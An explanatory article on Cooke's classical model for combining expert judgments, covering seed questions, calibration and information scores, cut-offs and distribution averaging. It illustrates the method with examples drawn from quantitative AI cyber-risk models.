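# Seed Questions and Performance Weighting in Cooke's Classical Model, Applied to Expert Panels on AI Risk

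## What the classical model does and why AI risk models might use it

The classical model is a procedure for estimating quantities that nobody can measure directly, using the judgment of several experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed it in the late 1980s, and practitioners often call it Cooke's method. Unlike an ordinary survey of expert opinion, it tests the experts. Along with the study's main questions, the analyst asks them questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Experts who do well on these test questions get more weight when the analyst combines everyone's answers to the main questions.

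Analysts have used the method for nuclear plants, volcanoes and bank risk. People who build numerical models of AI risk have a similar problem. They need many numbers but have little relevant data, and the specialists they consult disagree.

### Nodes, and who can estimate them

A risk model breaks a harmful event into steps and assigns a number to each. Every uncertain input is a node, and many nodes are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did.

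*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of this kind, built for the organisation SaferAI. One concerns a ransomware group of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. The group breaks into companies of 75 to 250 employees through unpatched internet-facing software, copies and encrypts their files, and demands money. Expected yearly damage is the number of such groups, times the attacks each one attempts in a year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the damage from a success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of six steps. Without AI, the model's starting values are 60 percent for gaining entry, 50 for running malicious code, 70 for obtaining higher privileges, 65 for moving through the network, 80 for deploying the encryption and about 30 for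 getting paid, which gives a little over 3 percent. Raising the first value from 60 to 75 percent would raise the probability of success, and therefore the expected damage, by a quarter.

When AI is added to the first step, the node becomes the probability that a ransomware group, helped by an AI system of stated ability, gains entry to a small company (the "entry node"). Murray and colleagues define the stated ability using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The expert supposes that the AI system can solve every task up to a certain difficulty and fails at most harder ones. If the supposed ability changes, the expert must estimate a new probability.

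Modelers have some evidence for the 60 percent, such as incident reports and surveys of victims, but very little for the same step with AI, so they might ask experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point to the shortage of data on harm that can be traced directly to the use of AI. They add that AI ability and attack statistics are both changing, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the statistics to AI ability.

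Scarce data alone does not make a question suitable for experts, however. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, rule out two kinds of question: those already settled by measurement, such as the speed of light, and those with no relevant science, such as the inclinations of a god. A suitable question lies in between, where theories and related measurements exist but the quantity itself cannot practically be measured. Their example is the toxicity of a substance in humans, for which animal data exist. The entry node looks like a fair candidate, since there are benchmark results and records of past intrusions but no direct measurement. But Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, pass on a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behavior. That warning has some force here because entry, unlike toxicity, depends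 on which targets attackers pick and when companies patch.

The entry node also requires two kinds of knowledge that few people have together. A machine learning specialist can judge what else a system could probably do if it solves a given benchmark task, and a cyber specialist knows why break-ins at companies of that size fail. A model of a biological attack needs someone who knows pathogens and laboratory work instead of the cyber specialist, and the SaferAI methodology paper suggests that people who know both biology and AI may be even rarer.

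The classical model's test questions have to come from the experts' own field, which is another reason to put these specialists on different panels. A virologist's score on questions about software patching would be a poor measure of her grasp of virology. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, note that researchers do not yet know how well experts apply their knowledge in adjacent fields. For studies that span several disciplines, they advise a balanced set of test questions or, if resources allow, separate panels.

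### What an expert states, and how it can be wrong

An expert in a classical-model study gives a subjective distribution, which describes how likely she thinks each possible answer is. She usually states only its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles rather than drawing the whole curve. In an invented example, a cyber specialist gives 62, 72 and 88 percent for the entry node. She is claiming a 5 percent chance that the true value is below 62 percent, a 50 percent chance that it is below 72 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it is above 88 percent. Her 90 percent range therefore runs from 62 to 88 percent.

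Since the node is itself a probability, the percentages can get confusing. It helps to think in frequencies and ask how many out of every thousand attempts by groups like this one, with this AI system, get in. The specialist thinks the count is probably near 720 and would be surprised by fewer than 620 or more than 880. Hanea and Nane suggest thinking in frequencies when a percentage is likely to be extreme, because in such cases people tend to put their 95% quantile at 100 percent. Taken literally, that answer leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the true value exceeds 100 percent.

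An expert is well calibrated if the true answers fall inside her ranges as often as she said they would. One question cannot show this. With twenty independent questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true answer below her 5% quantile, one above her 95% quantile, and nine in each of the two bands between. Luck will disturb the count, so the useful question is how much bad luck it would take to explain a poor result. Colson and Cooke work through a case with ten questions. An expert whose 90 percent ranges are honest expects one miss. She would have three or more misses about 7 percent of the time, four or more about 1 percent of the time, and five or more about 0.2 percent of the time. After five misses, bad luck is a strained excuse. The calibration score turns this reasoning into a single number, using all four bands and not only the misses. (Colson and Cooke prefer the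 name "statistical accuracy", because "calibration" can suggest that the analyst adjusts the experts' answers, as one would adjust an instrument. The analyst does not.)

Good calibration alone does not make an expert's answers useful. A cautious expert who gives enormous 90 percent ranges and never misses is in fact badly calibrated, since about one true value in ten should fall outside his ranges. But a perfectly calibrated expert has no misses on ten questions about 35 percent of the time, so a test of that length would hardly reveal his excess caution, and his ranges would still be too wide to be much use. The classical model therefore also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated. Colson and Cooke compare two 90 percent ranges for the share of a population exposed to a hazard, one from 3 to 90 percent and the other from 5 to 10 percent.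 The narrower range is far more useful, provided that the expert who gave it is well calibrated. Because anyone can be informative by writing down three numbers close together, the model lets calibration dominate.

### A study from start to finish

*How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) lists thirteen steps, seven of which come before the elicitation. The steps are easier to follow in a real case, such as the 2012 study by Rothlisberger and colleagues that Colson and Cooke describe. It examined the damage done by invasive species that reached the Great Lakes in the ballast and on the hulls of ocean-going ships after the St. Lawrence Seaway opened.

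The researchers first chose their target questions, which are the questions a study exists to answer and whose true answers are unknown when the experts give their judgments. There were 41, and many were counterfactual, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats would have landed in 2006 if the ships had never brought the species in. No later report could answer that question. The entry node is hypothetical in the same way whenever it assumes an AI system that does not exist yet.

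The seed questions came next. These are questions whose true answers the analyst knows or soon will know but the experts do not. Rothlisberger and colleagues wrote thirteen, about quantities such as the actual fish landings and sportfishing in 2006. Two federal agencies published those figures only after the experts had answered. A cyber panel might similarly be asked what share of some class of device remains unpatched four months after a fix comes out, with an unpublished scan as the answer key. Experts need only give a sensible range for each answer. Hanea and Nane recommend that analysts get a couple of specialists to help write the seed questions, and those specialists then cannot sit on the panel.

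The Great Lakes team chose experts by searching the literature and asking senior researchers for names. Nine people took part, including academics, consultants and government scientists. In a typical study, the analyst then pilots the questions and trains the experts, who may be excellent biologists but have never stated a quantile. Training covers practice questions and common mistakes. The briefing pack can include background reading on the target questions, but nothing that reveals the answer to a seed question.

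The next step is to elicit the experts' judgments. Cooke's original version called for interviewing each expert alone and face to face, though analysts now also use workshops and remote sessions. Every expert answers the seed and target questions in the same format.

Once the true answers are known, the analyst scores each expert on the seeds. All nine Great Lakes experts had strong credentials, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, on a scale where 1 is best. The analyst turns the scores into performance weights and uses them to average the experts' distributions into one for each target, which the literature calls the "decision maker". In the Great Lakes study, two experts received all the weight. Their combined answers gave a median loss of $138.3 million a year. Most of that was from sportfishing, where the median loss was $106 million, with a 5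 percent chance of more than $800 million. The researchers dropped wildlife viewing because the experts' ranges were so wide.

The analyst then checks how much the result depends on any one expert or seed question, gives the experts feedback, and documents the exercise so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

### Where the method came from and what it is for

The classical model grew out of nuclear safety. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardize expert judgment in 1975, opened the process to scientific review, and found that its experts differed widely, which raised the question of whom to believe. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed in 1988 that analysts score experts against data, and Cooke set out the full theory in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say the model is distinctive because it treats experts as statistical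 hypotheses. The quantiles an expert gives imply how often the true values should fall in each range, and an analyst can test this statistically. The word "classical" refers to classical hypothesis testing, in contrast to Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief and update it.

By 2008, Cooke and Goossens had reported on 45 panels with 521 experts. The method has since become a standard option in some regulatory settings. Sahlin (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports that the European Food Safety Authority's courses teach it as one of three standard methods, along with the Delphi and Sheffield methods.

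The classical model aims to treat expert judgments as scientific data, which others can inspect and which can turn out to be wrong. Cooke and Goossens call for what they term rational consensus. Before anyone sees the result, the experts and the people who commissioned the study agree on how the analyst will combine the answers. A party who later rejects the outcome has to name a requirement of scientific method that the procedure broke, but nobody has to adopt the combined distribution as a personal belief. Rational consensus depends on seed questions that the parties accept as relevant to the targets. Cooke and Goossens concede, importantly for AI risk, that if an analyst cannot find any, rational consensus is out of reach and the study should settle for a more modest goal, such as surveying the views in a field.

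### The two usual alternatives

The simplest alternative is equal weighting, in which each of nine experts, for example, gets a weight of one ninth. It needs no seed questions, so it costs less, and no expert has to be told that her weight is zero. Murray and colleagues use it in their cyber models, drawing on each expert equally often when they simulate the results. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that equal weights often do about as well as performance weights for central estimates, but they think performance weights describe uncertainty better. The Great Lakes study fits that pattern. The two schemes gave similar medians, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34 percent wider. Equal weighting also had a calibration score of only 0.044, against 0.928 for performance weighting. The calibration comparison is biased toward performance weighting, because the researchers set the weights and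 judged the outcome on the same thirteen questions, and how much of the advantage remains on new questions is disputed. The objection to equal weighting is that it gives statistically inaccurate experts as much influence as accurate ones. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate by the usual 5 percent standard.

The other common approach is to have the experts discuss their estimates. In the Delphi method they give estimates and reasons, see what the others wrote, and revise over several rounds, ideally toward agreement. The SaferAI cyber study used a method related to Delphi, in which nine specialists estimated, discussed their differences in a workshop, and estimated again. Discussion can catch mistakes. One of those specialists gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked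 it, and a colleague might notice that sort of slip. But forceful people can pull a group toward their view whether or not they are right, and agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Murray and colleagues checked whether their experts gave wider ranges when they stood further from the group's average, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. They noted that this does not measure calibration against the truth, since the entire group might be far off. Without some known answers, experts can only be checked against each other. Seed questions provide those answers and can be combined with discussion. Some analysts who use the classical model let experts talk over the wording and the evidence before each answers alone.

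## How an expert is scored on seed questions

Suppose a cyber panel answers the seed question about the share of devices still unpatched four months after a fix is released. Expert A's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 20, 40 and 70 percent. Expert B is more confident and answers 45, 50 and 56 percent. A later scan shows that the true figure is 58 percent, which is inside Expert A's 90 percent range and just outside Expert B's.

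A single miss is weak evidence about an expert, so the analyst scores each expert over the whole set of seed questions. Each expert gets a calibration score and an informativeness score, which the analyst later multiplies to get the expert's weight.

### From counts to a calibration score

Three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. For Expert A's answer above, the bins are 20 percent or less, 20 to 40, 40 to 70, and more than 70. She assigns these bins the probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The probabilities are the same for every question, so the analyst can pool questions with different units, such as percentages, dollars, and days.

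For N seed questions, the analyst counts how many true answers fell in each bin and divides each count by N. This gives the observed frequencies, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). A true answer equal to a quantile goes into the bin below that quantile.

The next step is to measure how far s is from p. The classical model uses relative information, which statisticians also know as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

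I(s | p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin contributes zero. The sum is zero when the observed frequencies match the stated probabilities exactly, and positive otherwise. Because each term depends on the ratio of observed frequency to stated probability, the same excess of answers adds more to the sum in an outer bin than in a middle one. With ten questions, an outer bin should receive half an answer on average and a middle bin four and a half. Three answers in an outer bin and seven in a middle bin are both 2.5 too many, but the first contributes 0.54 to the sum and the second 0.31.

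The analyst then multiplies by 2N to get the test statistic, 2N·I(s | p). Multiplying by N accounts for the number of questions, because luck can easily produce a given mismatch over ten questions but not over a hundred. With the factor of 2, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom if the expert's probabilities are right and the true answers fall into the bins independently of one another. This is the distribution of the sum of three squared, independent, standard normal variables. There are three degrees of freedom because the four frequencies add up to 1, so any three of them determine the fourth.

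The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this chi-square distribution is at least as large as the expert's statistic. This is roughly how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A statistic of zero gives a score of 1, and a large statistic gives a score near 0.

### Two experts with ten seed questions

Suppose that after ten questions Expert A's counts are (1, 4, 4, 1). Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.0693, and each middle bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.0471. The four terms add up to 0.0444. Multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of 0.89, which corresponds to a calibration score of 0.83.

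Expert B's counts are (3, 2, 2, 3). Six true answers fell outside his 90 percent ranges, where he had led the analyst to expect one. Each outer bin contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or 0.5375, and each middle bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or −0.1622. The sum is 0.751, the statistic is 15.0, and the calibration score is about 0.0018. (Hanea and Nane, who use the same two sets of counts, describe the second score as being of order 0.01, but their formula gives 0.0018.)

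The score falls quickly with more misses. The table shows the score on ten questions when the hits and misses are split as evenly as possible between the high and low sides.

| Misses | Counts | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 5, 5, 0) | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1 | (0, 5, 4, 1) | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | (1, 4, 4, 1) | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 3 | (1, 4, 3, 2) | 3.56 | 0.31 |
| 4 | (2, 3, 3, 2) | 6.22 | 0.10 |
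| 5 | (3, 3, 2, 2) | 10.62 | 0.014 |
| 6 | (3, 2, 2, 3) | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

On ten seed questions, two misses score better than one if they fall in opposite outer bins, even though a calibrated expert should expect only one miss. A single miss leaves one outer bin empty, while counts of (1, 4, 4, 1) are the closest that ten answers can come to the stated probabilities. An expert needs at least twenty questions to score exactly 1.

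An expert can also lose points by consistently guessing too low or too high. For example, the 90 percent ranges of an expert with counts (0, 0, 9, 1) contained the expected nine out of ten answers. But her score is only 0.003 because she consistently guessed too low, with every true answer above her median.

### Why a p-value can serve as a score

The calibration score is the p-value for the hypothesis that each true answer falls independently into one of the four bins with probabilities p. In an ordinary test, a researcher would reject the hypothesis if the p-value fell below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05. Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, insists that an analyst using the classical model instead treats the p-value as a measure of how well the data support an expert's probabilities. A score near 1 means good support, and a score near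 0 means that the probabilities are unlikely to be right.

Grading each answer separately and adding up the grades can miss poor calibration, as Nane and Cooke (2024) explain in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one half to heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Under the standard rules for grading single forecasts, she gets the same grade for heads as for tails, so her total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Yet 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against her probabilities. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, and a p-value for the set can detect this kind of pattern.

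The hypothesis also treats an expert's results on different seed questions as independent. If an expert saw the first few true answers fall outside her ranges, she would probably widen the rest, and her later results would then depend on her earlier ones. Cooke does not deny that experts learn like this, but he argues that whoever commissions the study wants experts who do not need to, so the analyst scores them against a standard of independence. A more serious difficulty is that true answers can be correlated because they share a cause, which depends on the choice of seed questions.

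When a p-value is used as a score, people can easily read too much into small differences. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical 5% and 95% quantiles on ten questions. The first had counts of (1, 4, 4, 1) and scored 0.83. The second gave different medians on four questions, and all four exactly matched the true answers. Because an exact match goes into the lower bin, the second expert's counts were (1, 6, 2, 1) and the score was only 0.39, despite the better answers. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that the gap between their scores is not a reason to rank one above the other, whereas a gap between a good score and one below 0.05 is meaningful.

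I find no fault with that advice as a reading of the scores, but it sits awkwardly with the model's own arithmetic.

The weights depend on the actual values of the scores, so if these two experts were equally informative, the one who scored 0.83 would get about twice the weight of the other.

### How rough the approximation is with ten questions

The chi-square distribution describes the statistic well only when there are many questions. With ten, there are just 286 possible sets of counts, so the statistic can take only certain separate values, while the chi-square distribution is continuous. No set of ten answers can come closer to the stated probabilities than Expert A's, so a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly every time. Her exact p-value is therefore 1, while the chi-square approximation gives 0.83. For Expert B, adding up the probabilities of all results at least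 as bad gives an exact p-value of about 0.0015, close to the approximate 0.0018.

The distortion affects averages too. An exact p-value from a smooth distribution would average 0.5 for calibrated experts. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) puts the average at 0.40 for the usual ten questions, and summing over all possible counts gives about 0.44. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports that in simulations with ten independent seeds, 2.9 percent of calibrated experts scored below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent an accurate approximation would have given.

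Nane and Cooke accept that the approximation is poor for small sets and can detect only large differences between experts, but they add that studies usually find large differences. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that in 49 studies the best and worst calibration scores on a panel generally differed by a factor of at least 10,000. Ten questions are enough to tell Expert A from Expert B, but not to rank Expert A against a colleague who scored 0.5.

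Scores from studies with different numbers of seed questions need adjusting before they can be compared. If Expert A had kept the same frequencies over twenty questions, with counts of (2, 8, 8, 2), her score would have been 0.62 instead of 0.83. To adjust the scores, Cooke keeps each expert's observed frequencies but uses the smaller of the two values of N in the formula for both.

### What the bins leave out

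The calibration score depends only on the four counts. The true figure for unpatched devices was 58 percent, above Expert B's 95% quantile of 56 percent, so it fell in his top bin. A true figure of 99 percent would have counted the same, although in a risk model an error of 2 percentage points would hardly matter and an error of 43 could be disastrous. The score also doesn't depend on which questions an expert missed. Expert B would score 0.0018 whether his six misses all came on the questions most like the study's targets or on the ones least like them.

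Other measures of calibration use the exact position of each true answer within an expert's distribution. Rongen and colleagues tried four of them on 530 experts from 49 studies. An expert who states three quantiles does not specify her distribution between or beyond them, so the analyst has to fill in a curve. The researchers did this once with flat segments and once with a smooth, flexible curve. On the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, 46 percent of the experts scored above 0.05 with flat segments but only 17 percent did with the smooth curve. On the bin-based score, 27 percent scored above 0.05 both times, because that score does not require a curve.

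Another of the four, a version of the continuous ranked probability score, rewarded experts whose ranges were too wide and did not detect those who consistently guessed too high or too low. The bins lose information, but the obvious replacements make an expert's score depend on a distribution shape that the analyst chose. For three-quantile answers, the bins seem safer, provided someone also checks how large the misses were.

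### The information score

An overcautious expert who never misses on ten questions still scores 0.55 for calibration, more than an expert who misses three, so the model also needs the information score.

The classical model again uses relative information to measure how concentrated an expert's distribution is, this time by comparing it with a flat one. Nane and Cooke point out that the width of the 90 percent range changes when meters are changed to kilometers, so widths cannot be averaged over questions about different things. They also want a measure that does not depend much on the far tails, about which three quantiles give very little information.

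A flat distribution needs a lowest and a highest value. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest value, L, and the largest value, U, among all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, if it is known. The analyst then extends the interval by 10 percent of its length on each side, so that it runs from L − 0.1(U − L) to U + 0.1(U − L). The flat distribution over this range is the background for every expert.

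The analyst also needs a full distribution for each expert. The standard choice spreads the stated probability evenly within each bin, with the two outer bins ending at the edges of the range. Of all the distributions that fit the expert's three quantiles, this one is closest to the background, so it adds as little as possible to what she said. Let r₁ to r₄ be the fractions of the range that her four bins occupy. Her information score for the question is:

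p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

An expert's information score on a seed question is zero if her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles lie 5, 50 and 95 percent of the way along the range, because her distribution is then flat. The score rises as she concentrates her probability in a smaller part of the range. The analyst averages her scores across all the seed questions to get her overall information score.

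In the unpatched devices example, if the range is 0 to 100 percent, Expert A's quantiles of 20, 40 and 70 divide it into bins that occupy 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30 of the range. Her four terms are −0.069, 0.365, 0.182 and −0.090, which sum to a score of 0.39. Expert B's quantiles of 45, 50 and 56 give fractions of 0.45, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.44. His terms are −0.110, 0.989, 0.907 and −0.109, which sum to 1.68. Both results are within the span of information scores, 0.25 to 3.81, that Hanea and Nane found among 322 experts in studies from before 2006. Half of those experts scored above 1.47.

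Cooke calls the information score "slow" and the calibration score "fast". Halving the width of both middle bins adds only about 0.9 × ln 2, or 0.62, to the information score, minus a small amount because the outer bins get wider. Expert B's information score on this question is a little over four times Expert A's, but Expert A's calibration score is about 460 times Expert B's, so Expert B's greater precision cannot make up for his poor calibration.

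### Quantities that span orders of magnitude

A flat background works badly for a quantity like the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack, where plausible answers might run from $100,000 to $10 billion. Suppose one expert gives quantiles of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. On a flat background, 99 percent of the range lies above her highest quantile, so she gets a very high information score of 4.72 even though her 90 percent range covers a factor of 100. A second expert gives much tighter quantiles of $5 million, $10 million and $20 million and scores 5.89, only a quarter more.

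Taking logarithms first solves this problem. Each tenfold increase then takes up the same fraction of the range, and the two experts score 0.56 and 1.60. Cooke applies the 10 percent extension to the logged values as well. Hanea and Nane suggest the log scale when the experts' answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb with no theory behind it, and say the analyst can check whether the choice affects the results. The choice of scale does not affect calibration scores, because taking logarithms does not move a true answer from one bin to another.

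### What the information score depends on

Expert A's score of 0.39 assumed a range of 0 to 100. Hanea and Nane consider that a safe range for percentages, but Excalibur, a free program for the classical model, does not let the analyst fix the range in advance. If Experts A and B were the whole panel, the lowest quantile would be 20 and the highest 70, so the rule would give a range of 15 to 75. Expert A's distribution is nearly flat over that range, so her score would fall to 0.04, while Expert B's would be 1.23. If Expert C then joined and answered 10, 30 and 85, the range would widen to 2.5 to 92.5, and the scores would rise to 0.30 for Expert A and 1.58 for Expert B. The ratio of Expert B's score to Expert A's would fall from 34 to about 5, although neither had changed an answer. Averaging over ten questions will reduce this effect unless Expert C gives wide answers throughout. Calibration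 scores do not change when someone joins the panel.

Extending the range by more than 10 percent makes every expert look more informative and shrinks the relative differences between them. Information scores from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable, even when the questions are similar.

A high score does not always mean a narrow range, either. On a scale of 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane compare an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 with one whose percentiles are 15, 17 and 75. The second expert's 90 percent range is three times as wide, but both score about 1.15 because the second puts 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17. The two answers would be very different for someone who needs to know how bad the worst case might be.

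The true answer affects the information score only by occasionally stretching the range. The analyst can therefore calculate information scores for target questions too, but there is no calibration score for those questions to show whether an expert's narrow range was justified.

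## How scores become weights and one combined distribution

To turn two scores into a weight, the analyst multiplies an expert's calibration score, C, by her average information score, I. The product is her combined score. If C is below a cut-off, written α, the analyst replaces the product with zero:

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 if C < α

Dividing each expert's w by the panel's total gives the performance weights, which add up to 1.

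If the information scores of Experts A and B on the unpatched devices question, 0.39 and 1.68, were also their averages over all ten seeds, Expert A's combined score would be 0.83 × 0.39, or 0.324, and Expert B's would be 0.0018 × 1.68, or 0.0030. Expert A would get 99 percent of the weight and Expert B 1 percent, although Expert B's information score is about four times as high. Any cut-off above 0.0018 would remove Expert B.

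The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights. On the 0 to 100 range, Expert A's answer implies a 65 percent chance that the share of unpatched devices is 50 percent or less, and Expert B's implies a 50 percent chance. Equal weights would give 57.5 percent, and performance weights give just under 65. The analyst repeats this for every value in the range to get the full combined distribution. Its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles round to 20, 40 and 70 percent, the same as Expert A's.

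### Why calibration dominates

Calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, the best calibration score on a panel was typically about 890,000 times the worst. In the studies from before 2006, information scores differed by a factor of about 15 at most. To match Expert A's combined score, Expert B would need an information score of about 180, which means halving his ranges nearly 300 times.

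Information scores therefore matter mainly when experts have similar calibration. If Expert B had also scored 0.83 for calibration, his narrower ranges would have given him 81 percent of the weight.

Because calibration dominates the weights, they are also sensitive to a few answers. If Expert B had missed four of the ten questions instead of six, split evenly between high and low, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his weight would have risen from near zero to about a third.

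### Choosing the cut-off

The formula requires a cut-off but does not set its value. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025) describes three common choices: a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, a value low enough to keep every expert, and an optimized value.

To optimize the cut-off, the analyst tries setting it to each expert's calibration score. The lowest score keeps the whole panel, the next lowest drops the worst-calibrated expert, and so on until only the best-calibrated expert is left. For each cut-off, the analyst forms the combined distribution on every seed question, reads off its three quantiles, and scores them as if they came from one more expert. The analyst then chooses the cut-off with the highest combined score.

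Cooke and Goossens describe a panel of three portfolio managers and two risk analysts who estimated rents for a property investment firm. The sixteen seeds were office rent indices for large Dutch cities. The table shows the experts' scores and their weights under three cut-offs.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight, no cut-off | Weight, cut-off 0.05 | Weight, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
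| Manager 1 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.283 | 66% | 67% | 100% |
| Manager 2 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.141 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Manager 3 | 0.020 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst 2 | 0.004 | 0.61 | 0.003 | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst 1 | 0.00006 | 1.54 | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |

Optimization gave Manager 1 all the weight, even though Manager 2's calibration score of 0.15 was well above the usual 0.05 standard. A perfectly calibrated expert would score 0.15 or lower by chance about one time in seven. Hanea and Nane advise against ranking experts on small differences in calibration, and their advice matters more when the cut-off is optimized, because a small difference can then determine whether an expert gets any weight.

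The optimum is also limited to the sets of experts that a calibration cut-off can select. Managers 1 and 3 together would have scored higher than Manager 1 alone, but any cut-off that admits Manager 3 also admits Manager 2, who is better calibrated. Cooke and Goossens accept this loss because, when they searched for the weights that maximized the combined score, those weights did not generally reflect how well each expert had done.

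Optimization also does not guarantee a better result than the best expert's. Hanea and Nane describe a defense study with thirteen seeds in which three experts tied for the highest possible calibration score, 0.928. A cut-off cannot separate experts who tie, so all three received weight, and their combined distribution performed worse than each did alone. Removing one of the three restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlation between the experts' answers caused the drop, but they do not know what kind of correlation has this effect.

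### Global weights and item weights

So far each expert has had one weight for the whole study, called a global weight, based on her average information score. The analyst can instead use item weights, which are based on her information score for each question, so her weight varies by question while her calibration score stays the same.

Suppose two experts have equal calibration scores. The first has an information score of 0.5 on a question about ransomware and 2.0 on one about patching, and the second has 1.0 on both. Global weights based on these two questions give the first expert 56 percent of the weight on both. Item weights give her 33 percent on ransomware and 67 percent on patching. If she widened her ransomware range because she knew less about ransomware, item weights give her more influence on the question she knows more about.

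That depends on experts knowing where they know less. Cooke and Goossens cite anecdotal evidence that item weights improve as experts get more training in stating probabilities. In the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane re-ran, item weights produced a more informative combined distribution than global weights in 57 percent of cases but a better-calibrated one in only 21 percent. These figures come from the same seeds that set the weights, so they overstate how well both schemes perform.

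With item weights, an expert who is overconfident about one target question gets more weight on that question, and there is no known answer to check the estimate against. On a panel about AI-assisted attacks, an expert may hold one unusually firm view about what the next systems will do, so global weights seem the more cautious choice unless item weights clearly perform better on the seed questions.

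### Averaging distributions is not averaging quantiles

Averaging the experts' 5% quantiles, medians, and 95% quantiles separately gives a different answer from combining their distributions, and the difference can be large when experts disagree. Colson and Cooke note that unwary practitioners often average the quantiles because it is easier.

Return to the entry node, the probability that an AI-assisted ransomware group gets into a small company. Suppose one expert thinks the AI system hardly helps and answers 58, 62 and 66 percent. Another thinks it helps enormously and answers 84, 88 and 92. With equal weights, the two methods give:

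| Method | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the quantiles | 71 | 75 | 79 |
| Average the distributions | 58.4 | 75 | 91.6 |

The two methods give matching medians but different ranges. Averaging the quantiles assigns a 90 percent probability to the interval from 71 to 79, to which each expert gave only about 1.4 percent. Averaging the distributions preserves the experts' disagreement, producing one hump around each expert's estimate and very little probability between them. In a risk model, averaging the quantiles would produce a fairly precise entry probability in a range that both experts thought very unlikely.

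Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives the variance of the averaged distribution for two equally weighted experts with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

variance = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

The first term is the experts' average uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. If the two experts' distributions were normal curves with standard deviations of about 2.4 percentage points, the averaged distribution would have a standard deviation of about 13. The quantile average would have a standard deviation of about 2.4, however far apart the experts were.

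Some researchers defend quantile averaging. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. They argue that it can be the better forecast even when the probability average is already overconfident, and they test both methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, point out that averaging distributions can spread the result too widely. This is a danger if the individual experts are well calibrated, because averaging their distributions adds their disagreement to ranges that were already wide enough.

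But most experts in classical-model studies have been overconfident, so the extra width is a useful correction. Cooke found that the equal-weight quantile average had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 of 49 studies, while the equal-weight average of distributions scored that low in only 2. Neither method uses the seeds to set weights, so this comparison avoids the bias that favors performance weights.

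The classical model takes a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' distributions. An alternative is the geometric average, which multiplies the experts' densities together and takes a root. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, avoid it partly because if any one expert gives a value zero probability, the combined distribution does too.

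### What the score does for honesty

A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert can maximize her expected score only by reporting what she believes. Cooke and Goossens claim only that the weight formula, with a positive cut-off, is an asymptotically strictly proper scoring rule for average probabilities.

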